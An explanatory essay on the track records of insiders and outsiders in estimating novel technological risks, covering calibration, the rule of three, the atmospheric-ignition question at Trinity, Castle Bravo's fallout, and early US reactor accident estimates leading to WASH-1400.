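# Track records of insiders and outsiders on earlier novel technological risks

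## What insiders and outsiders are, and how a risk estimate can be scored

People have to judge how dangerous a new technology is before it has an accident record. In the 1940s physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Later, engineers had to estimate how often nuclear reactors would melt down and Space Shuttles would fail. Biologists had to judge what might go wrong when they spliced genes from one organism into another, and physicists had to judge whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. The people who knew most about each technology tended to work on it, or for an organisation that wanted it to go ahead. People outside these groups usually knew less and had less to gain, and they sometimes gave very different answers.

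A novel hazard is a possible harm from a technology whose accident record is missing or too short to give a rate. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about its danger. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, most of them generalist forecasters with good records on short-range questions, gave 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, and nobody can wait until 2100 to see which is closer. Older disputes about technological risk may help because some of them have had decades to play out. If the people closest to a technology regularly underestimated its risks, or their critics regularly overestimated them, that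 would be a reason to trust one side more today.

### Knowledge and stake

An insider is an expert in a technology who belongs to the field, firm or agency that builds or promotes it. An outside expert has relevant technical training but no stake in the technology. A generalist judges the technology's risks without training in the field, for example as a professional forecaster or a member of a citizen panel. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

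Knowledge and stake are separate traits, and a simple split between insiders and outsiders mixes them. "Outsider" would cover both a university engineer who takes no money from the nuclear industry and a juror who has never seen a reactor. If outsiders did better, nobody could tell whether independence had helped them or their lack of training had merely done no harm. Some institutions already assess the two traits separately. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, picks its advisory group for knowledge and experience and, separately, for the absence of real or apparent conflicts of interest (IARC 2018). Candidates have to declare their employment, consulting, investments and research funding. The two tests can conflict, since the people who know a narrow hazard best have often spent their careers in the field that produces it.

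Surveys of toxicologists give some idea of how a stake relates to the views of people with similar training. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and the public, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. In Britain, *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) found that industry toxicologists had more favourable attitudes to chemicals and their use than academic ones. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian replication, linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their affiliation, gender and worldview. These surveys don't show which toxicologists were right. They also don't show that the employer changed anyone's mind, because people who are comfortable with chemicals may be more willing to take jobs in the chemical industry.

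A stake can also push people towards alarm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that wanting a particular result can bias a risk model, whether the modeller is an advocate hoping to find safety or a protester hoping to find danger. So an outside expert who has campaigned against a technology for ten years has a stake too, even if no company pays them. As for closeness to a technology, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people nearest a technology trust it most and those ignorant of it fear it.

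According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity recruited domain experts and superforecasters. These categories sort people by knowledge and forecasting record, not by what they stand to gain or lose. A domain expert on pandemics might run a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses or work for a charity that wants such laboratories closed.

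Roles change over time too. An engineer who resigns from a reactor company and testifies against it still has inside knowledge but no longer draws a salary there, and may now have a stake in being proved right. A university physicist who joins a laboratory's safety review may start as an outside expert and become a colleague of the laboratory's staff. It therefore makes sense to classify people by the position they held when they made the estimate.

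Insiders and outsiders also shouldn't be classified by how things turned out, because if "expert" meant "whoever proved right", experts would have a perfect record by definition. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, discuss the argument that one can tell who the real experts in a dispute were only after it has settled. They answer that political decisions come before scientific consensus, so decision-makers need some way to recognise expertise earlier. They also hold that someone with long specialist experience can be an expert without a degree.

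### Why calibration needs many forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. Chance alone would move the count by three or so either way, so thirty would be a clear sign of poor calibration. A single forecast of 10% is weak evidence about the forecaster's calibration, whether or not the event happens. Checking "one in a million" estimates directly would take millions of comparable forecasts.

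A dispute about a novel hazard usually produces only one outcome, or a handful, to check estimates against. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates the problem with a pair of dice. Seven is the most likely total, at about 17%, and two is among the least likely, at about 3%, but rolling a two does not show that those figures were wrong. The report applies the same reasoning to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which computes the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine. The next reactor accident will not by itself show whether the analysts were right, regardless of how likely they rated the path it follows.

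Forecasting tournaments get round the shortage by asking many questions, but rare events cause difficulty there as well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, covers the 38 questions out of 172 that had known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned low-probability events that did not happen. Anyone who always answers "it won't happen" will score well on rare hazards until one arrives. (Accuracy on those 38 questions also had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risks.)

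### Comparing two estimates by their likelihoods

Even a single outcome allows a weaker test. Take two rival estimates and ask how probable each of them made the thing that actually happened. Statisticians call that probability the likelihood of the estimate. If one estimate gave the outcome a probability of 0.8 and the other gave it 0.1, the outcome favours the first by eight to one. For a constant accident risk of p per year, the likelihood after n years without an accident is

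L(p) = (1 − p)ⁿ

and the ratio between two estimates p₁ and p₂ is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ ÷ (1 − p₂)ⁿ

A hypothetical example illustrates what the test can and cannot do. Suppose a machine runs for 20 years, and four people have each given a different estimate of the annual chance of an accident.

| Estimated chance per year | Likelihood after 20 years with no accident | Likelihood after 20 years with exactly one accident |
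|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |

Twenty years without an accident favour a risk estimate of 1% a year over one of 10% by nearly seven to one. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now put about 87% on the lower one. The same record favours one in a million over one in a thousand by a ratio of only 1.02, which moves even odds to 50.5%. To reach a seven-to-one ratio between those two estimates, the machine would have to run for about 1,900 years without an accident. A single accident, however, would favour one in a thousand over one in a million by nearly a thousand to one. So when both sides of a dispute give small figures, a clean record can provide almost no evidence about which is right, even if the figures differ a thousandfold, while an accident can be strong evidence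 against the lower one.

The formula assumes that every year is alike, which is rarely true of real technologies. Siu and colleagues object to simple counts of world reactor accidents because such counts treat plants of different designs as identical and ignore improvements that operators have made over time. If an operator adds safeguards because of a pessimist's 10% estimate and no accident follows, the accident-free years are evidence about the machine with the safeguards, but the estimate was about the machine without them. The ratio also only ranks the estimates that people offered, all of which could be badly wrong.

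### The rule of three, and estimates versus bounds

Sometimes there is no rival estimate, only a run of n trials in which nothing went wrong. The usual question is then how high the risk per trial, p, could be without making such a run very surprising. Setting the chance of a clean run at 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications in series of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 1%. The 20 quiet years above are too few for the rule to be accurate, and the exact limit for them is 13.9% a year.

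That 13.9% is a risk bound, meaning that the probability is no higher than this if the argument behind it holds. An estimate is somebody's best judgment of the probability itself. The two should be scored differently, because an estimate can be too high or too low, while a bound is wrong only if the true probability is above it. An engineer who says "below 14%" may agree with one who says "about one in a million", but a historian who reads the bound as an estimate will conclude that the first engineer was far too pessimistic.

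Siu and colleagues count no large early releases from US reactors in about 3,840 reactor-years. A large early release is a rapid escape of radioactive material before measures such as evacuation take effect, and a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Plant operators' own estimates ran from 8 in 100 million to 3 in 100,000. If every plant had run at the highest of those rates, the chance of seeing no such releases would still have been about 89%, and at the lowest it would have been above 99.9%. The record therefore barely helps to choose between estimates that differ nearly 400-fold.

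Estimating a rate from zero events requires a prior, a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. Siu and colleagues set out three standard priors meant to express something close to ignorance. One gives a mean rate of about 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000. Putting the other two through their formula gives means of about 13 in 100,000 and 0.9 in 100,000, so the highest of the three means is about fourteen times the lowest. They caution that anyone who needs such a figure for a decision should build a prior from what is known.

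*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as the estimate can backfire when the figure goes into further calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the overstatement compounds. If two independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests, and each really fails 1% of the time, the bound for each is 3%. The true chance that both fail together is 1 in 10,000, but multiplying the bounds gives 9 in 10,000, so a threefold overstatement becomes ninefold. Using the bound also distorts comparisons. A new procedure with 30 clean cases gets a bound of 10%, while an old one with two failures in a hundred gets an estimate of 2%, so the procedure that has never failed looks five times worse.

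### What else can be judged when outcomes cannot

For many novel hazards, the likelihoods will be nearly equal and the bounds loose, but it is still possible to check whether anyone has found errors in the argument. Ord and colleagues stress that a probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. They recommend that other people repeat the calculation independently, and that analysts test a model on the smaller, more common failures it also predicts. Reactor analysts can do some of this by counting how often parts such as pumps fail. Siu and colleagues report general agreement between operating data on components and the values in earlier risk assessments. This agreement only modestly supports the final figure, because analysts take component rates from operating experience in the first place, and the total also depends on whether they have thought of all the ways an accident could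 start.

A risk estimate can also be scored on the width of its stated uncertainty. Overconfident experts give ranges that miss the true value. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes this as one of the most prevalent problems in work with expert judgment. In that study, of risks to New Zealand bays, group workshops led experts to widen their ranges. According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges for reactor risk typically span a factor of ten or more, but they usually cover only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, not the chance that the model itself is wrong. A later, better estimate that falls outside an earlier range is evidence of overconfidence, even if no accident has occurred.

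How people respond to criticism is harder to measure, but there is often a good record of whether they published the calculation and whether they answered the strongest objection or only the weakest. Ord and colleagues suggest building criticism into the assessment, with a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger, each responding to the other over repeated rounds. An estimate that has survived this process deserves more trust than one that only its supporters have read, though it could still be wrong if both teams share a mistaken assumption.

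Finally, an estimate can be scored by the direction of later revisions. If successive estimates keep moving the same way, the early ones were probably biased in the opposite direction. Reactor analysts have revised in both directions. Siu and colleagues note that the first assessments relied on expert judgment for how often accident-triggering disturbances occur, and that these judgments proved too pessimistic when compared with later statistics. But a French study in 1990 found that the risk of core damage while a reactor is shut down or at low power could, under some conditions, rival the risk at full power, and analysts had to add a new class of accidents to their models. Revisions can reflect changes in the plants as well as better modelling, and only better modelling counts against the earlier estimate. The estimated chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States fell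 from about 1 in 100 a year in the mid-1990s to about 1 in 200 two decades later, and Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to each.

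## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who first asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the Earth's atmosphere were building it themselves. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the bomb during the Second World War, worked in secret, so insiders decided when the concern had been resolved, and no outside expert or generalist could check their answer.

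### The question in 1942

*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which the nuclear physicist Hans Bethe described how the question arose. In 1942 Bethe was at Berkeley with J. Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and others, working on the theory of a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Teller was already thinking about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release far more energy, and he asked what a fission explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made it hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, those reactions might heat the air around them and could spread around the world.

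Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) cites Compton's memoir that the two concluded they needed more experiments to confirm that no runaway reaction would happen. Bethe meanwhile calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei would overcome their electrical repulsion and found fusion "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon accepted this, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

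It is harder to establish how sure the group was by July 1945, when it exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test. Bethe told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that it never came to mind at the test. Other insiders remembered more doubt. In passages quoted by Future and Cosmos (2018), the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance. Ellsberg also reports that David Hawkins, the project's official historian, insisted that no calculation before the first bombs exploded had shown the chance to be zero. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who reproduces the letter on Nuclear Secrecy Blog, points out that Teller had a reason to emphasize the earlier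 uncertainty, because it made his new assurances about the hydrogen bomb sound firmer.

Bethe's wording became more definite over time. According to Time, he told a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that there was "no chance whatever". The earlier phrase probably better reflects what he and his colleagues believed in 1945, because by 1976 they had measurements they had lacked at Trinity.

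### The energy balance in LA-602

The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Wellerstein has found references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen it, and he is not certain that the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before the test.

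A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei throw out fast fragments, which collide with other nuclei and keep them hot. Some of the energy leaks to electrons, and electrons moving at high speed among nuclei give off X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes and cannot heat the next region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out both rates over a range of temperatures and defined a safety factor:

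safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the safety factor is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists explicitly chose to overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that practically every collision with enough energy led to fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that disputes an AI researcher's use of the story, works through the figures and reports that energy is lost thousands of times faster than it is produced at lower temperatures, but only 1.6 times faster at the worst point.

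The case for safety did not rest only on the factor of 1.6, which is a small margin when the whole planet is at risk. The margin is smallest at billions of degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. The explosion would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because in a smaller one the fast fragments would fly out before passing on their energy. According to the LessWrong post, the Trinity bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. Electrons in a ball that large would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which adds to the margin.

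Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless ended with doubts. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed a "distant possibility" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. They noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still spread catastrophic radioactive contamination around the world. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation. The project's official history used the same results but was less cautious, describing the impossibility of ignition as "assured by science and common sense".

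### Later checks

The further work took about thirty years, and weapons scientists did or commissioned much of it. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles. Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, reports that Breit's group improved the method and reached essentially the same conclusion. Around the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the laboratory did not directly tell the experimenters what the measurements were for. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than they had calculated.

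In 1975 an outside expert, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley, reopened the question in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" and called for the calculations to be repeated on a modern computer. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory did so, and its director described the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975). The Livermore team assumed a bomb of 375 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) and let nitrogen fuse five times as readily as the size of its nuclei implies. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily in water, the reactions added 0.006%. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that ignition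 would require an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the largest ever exploded.

Bethe was right. Experimenters later measured the quantity that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had guessed, and found that the guess had erred on the cautious side. Batzel could cite measurements of this kind from the open scientific literature, which physicists with no connection to a weapons laboratory could check. These measurements are better evidence than the safe Trinity test, which was almost as likely if the risk was three in a million as if it was zero.

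### The three-in-a-million figure

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Compton had decided the project should proceed only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. Buck reported that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan's retelling gives the number as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

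Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation produced Compton's figure. His paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, mainly criticises the risk bounds that physicists had offered for particle colliders. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which one could be derived. It argues that the necessary conditions cannot arise. That argument may have left something out, but the energy balance provides no way to estimate the probability that it did. In 2000 Kent also asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Bethe had already told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

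Bethe was not a neutral witness by then, but Kent's first reason does not depend on his testimony. It would also be an odd coincidence if an honest calculation had come out just under a limit that Compton had set in advance.

Kent still thinks Compton probably said something like what Buck wrote, since he seems never to have corrected her, and being accused of gambling with humanity would have given him good reason to. In that case the figure is the level of risk Compton thought acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The three-in-a-million figure should not go into a table of insiders' forecasts as an estimate of the danger.

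### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, scientists at the same laboratory got a different prediction wrong. In the Castle Bravo test, on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Wellerstein explains on Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they had assumed only one of two isotopes (forms of the same element) in the fuel would react, but the other reacted too.

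Fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached inhabited atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history, count about 665 islanders who received excessive doses. The authorities had to evacuate Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik, and people on Utirik were still waiting to leave two days after the explosion. The fallout also irradiated American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public anger over the test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

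How wrong the scientists were depends on which of their figures is used. A Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) post gives their maximum prediction as 6 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet disagree, citing a message of 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave an upper limit of 15 megatons. The designers wrote that a yield this high was "not expected" but that safety planning should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, had already set the distances for aircraft by assuming an even higher yield. On this account, the actual yield was more than twice the best estimate but just within the upper limit. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they are insiders describing a mistake by other insiders, but a dated message from before the test is good evidence.

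The bound did not protect the islanders, because the fallout forecast failed separately. The planners drew a wedge-shaped zone of possible danger, starting 15 miles wide and reaching 500 miles downwind, and would not test if that zone included inhabited islands. Yet the cloud from a 7-megaton test later in the same series spread to 45 miles across within ten minutes. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the atolls even if Bravo had performed as designed. They also reject the public explanation by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the wind had shifted. The wind forecast was off by about 10 degrees at the important heights, which was within the normal error of such forecasts.

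### Why one judgment held and the other failed

Insiders sounded similarly confident about atmospheric ignition and about Bravo's fallout. In the letter to Fermi, Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. Bravo's planners trusted their fallout forecast enough to leave people on Rongelap. Eight years earlier, the Navy had moved the same community away for two much smaller explosions at Bikini because nobody knew how far contamination would travel. An islander could not have told from the scientists' confidence alone which assurance was sound.

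LA-602 and the prediction of Bravo's yield each involved a nuclear reaction that physicists did not fully understand. LA-602 assumed that the reaction was about as strong as it could be, so any error probably overstated the danger. The Bravo prediction left the reaction out, so an error there could only make the explosion bigger than predicted. Bravo exceeded its predicted yield by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size in LA-602's production rate would have cut the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to 0.64, low enough for the reaction to sustain itself, but it would have barely reduced the hundred-million-fold shortage of energy. That shortage, much more than the safety factor, is why Bethe's assurance could survive errors as large as Bravo's.

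The designers of the Castle Bravo test underestimated its yield because they did not know enough. Self-interest does little to explain the error, since they had nothing to gain by expecting a smaller explosion. Convenience may have played a larger part in the decision not to move the islanders, but that is harder to establish. The two questions were picked because their answers differ, so they cannot show how often insiders are wrong.

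Outside experts did no better on the physics of ignition. Dudley was wrong, and so was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, who wrote to Bethe in March 1946 worrying that an underwater test might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He also objected more generally that nobody, however clever, can foresee all the results of an experiment so far beyond existing knowledge. Bethe could answer the worry about the sea, but the Bravo test in 1954 supported the general objection, because its designers overlooked a reaction in their own fuel.

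## How reactor accident probabilities were estimated before Three Mile Island

Edward Teller, who asked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the air, later led the Reactor Safeguards Committee, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor hazards. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because radioactive fragments in it continue to decay. Without cooling, the fuel melts and can release those fragments. Reactor safety therefore depended on the pumps, valves and operators that kept the fuel cool. Someone had to judge how often they would fail, because physics could not settle that question the way it had settled the one about the atmosphere.

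### One in a million as a target and as an estimate

At first the committee relied on distance. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its proposal that nobody should live within 0.01 × √P miles of a reactor producing P kilowatts, which is five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. The rule soon became unworkable because the zones around the AEC's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, reached past the edge of the site. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the committee also suggested in 1950 that it would stop worrying if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was only one in a million.

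General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford for the government, tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating such a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and the failure records did not suit the method. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know reactors and the engineers did not know statistics. In 1964 GE admitted that its later efforts had also failed.

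The first official estimate of the probability of a major reactor accident came from a poll of experts. It appeared in the AEC's 1957 report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which Congress had requested while preparing a law on compensation for reactor accidents. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor that lost its cooling water while its emergency cooling and containment building also failed. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The experts' answers on probability were in the range of one in a million per reactor-year, but the AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

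The experts' answer matched the one-in-a-million level the safeguards committee had said it wanted seven years earlier. That may be a coincidence, but the figure, like Compton's three in a million, had served as a threshold for acceptable risk before anyone offered it as an estimate, and nobody had calculated the probability in between.

### The 1965 update

In 1964 the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy asked the AEC to update WASH-740. Power reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the worst-case estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that a proper estimate of the accident's probability would put this number in context.

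Planning Research Corporation, an outside contractor, used the limited operating data to estimate that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. This gave the AEC little reassurance, since a fleet of 1,000 reactors might then have two major accidents a year. But the figure was an upper limit, and by the rule of three it takes about 1,500 accident-free reactor-years to support a limit of one in 500, and 3 million to support a limit of one in a million. The contractor's figure was therefore compatible with the 1957 poll and mainly reflected how little operating data there was.

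The AEC also obtained what it called a "quasi-quantitative" estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the safety systems. It put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Wellock points out that even at the upper end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The upper end was also 200,000 times lower than the contractor's bound. The AEC's regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. For some years it went back to arguing qualitatively that reactors were safe, citing conservative design and several layers of protection.

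### General Electric and the failed shutdown

Until 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission could argue that a containment building would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the fuel. That year its advisers recognised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the nuclear establishment then had to call a severe accident possible but very improbable. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade organisation, would not concede even that, and considered research on extreme accidents unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

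The probabilities became openly disputed in 1969. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, drew attention to routine malfunctions, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system, that require a reactor to shut down automatically. These happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed. At those rates, if the United States built 1,000 reactors, about one a year would fail to shut down.

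All four reactor manufacturers argued that an accident in which a reactor failed to shut down after a disturbance was not credible. GE put the chance of a failed shutdown at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per disturbance, or about one in 400 trillion. At one disturbance per reactor per year, 1,000 reactors would have one failed shutdown in roughly 400 billion years. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the probability at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Even the lowest of these estimates is about 40 billion times GE's.

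Multiplication easily produces numbers as small as GE's. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, all five will fail together once in 10¹⁵ demands, provided that no single cause can disable more than one of them. Epler had allowed for shared causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to every device. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

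Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, privately called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". He also wrote that analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every kind of failure, that their models matched real accidents, or that they had enough failure data. Yet the AEC was leaving the worst class of accident out of its environmental reviews because it judged the probability to be 10⁻⁸, too low for such an accident to be credible.

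GE sold reactors, and the low figure was in its interest. But Epler and Hanauer also worked in or for the nuclear establishment, so this was a dispute among insiders. Those who advised the regulator were far less optimistic than GE, and they had found a specific error in its reasoning.

The argument prompted the regulatory staff to write down a numerical goal for the first time. A reactor's chance of a major accident should be no more than one in a million per year, and the chance of one by any single route should be no more than one in 10 million. Nobody could check from experience whether reactors met these limits. By the rule of three, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without an accident by a given route to support the second limit.

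### Why the AEC commissioned a new study

The AEC tried again mainly to get rid of WASH-740, a favourite text of antinuclear campaigners. R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, hoped that a new study would "bury WASH-740". The AEC had refused to release the 1965 update, but when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for it, the agency promised a complete revision instead. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency also pressed it to justify the claim that the worst accidents were not credible. Wellock's short history for students, the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, attributes the study's origins and later troubles to the AEC's role as a promoter of nuclear power.

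The AEC's credibility was poor by then, so it chose someone from outside the agency to lead the study: Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen warned that the result would be imprecise. Hanauer, who met him in March 1972 to plan the work, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

James Ramey, an influential commissioner and strong supporter of nuclear power, remembered the failure of the 1965 update and did not want Rasmussen to calculate consequences until he had convincing probabilities. When a colleague defended the wider study, Ramey answered, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He relented at the end of May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million. Rasmussen had done little of the planned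 analysis by then, and Wellock calls the figure "more judgment than method". Meanwhile, Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, had threatened to sue to obtain the 1965 update, and the AEC had concluded that it would have to release it. That September, before his team had finished its calculations, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

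Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project day to day, had a different aim. He thought risk assessment could help regulators settle technical disputes such as the one over failed shutdowns. About 60 people took part over three years, and the study cost about $4 million. Most of them came from the AEC, its national laboratories and its contractors, and the AEC paid Rasmussen as a consultant. The study was therefore insiders' work, even though its director came from a university.

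### Event trees, fault trees and two plants

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, appeared as a draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and transferred its regulatory work to the new NRC, which published the final version.

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail and used them to represent about 100. Surry 1, in Virginia, was a pressurized-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a separate steam circuit. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, was a boiling-water reactor, in which the cooling water itself turns to steam. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating. The team argued that using them to represent all 100 would overstate the risk, because later plants had to meet stricter requirements. But some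 results depended on details of the two designs. At Surry, for example, two reactors shared one of their emergency diesel generators, so if the grid failed, one of the reactors could lose power to part of its backup water supply.

The team drew event trees for each plant. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a large pipe break, and branches at each system that could limit the damage. A simplified tree in the report has four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment. Each can work or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sequences. About half are impossible, because the other three systems can't run without electric power. The probability of a remaining sequence is the probability of the pipe break multiplied by the probabilities of the failures that follow. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and emergency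 cooling fails after one in 100 breaks, that sequence occurs once in a million reactor-years.

For Surry, the full trees contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences. Removing the physically impossible ones left about 650, and dropping those too unlikely to affect the total left 78. In 51 of the 78, the core could melt if a single safety system failed or one catastrophic event occurred, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel.

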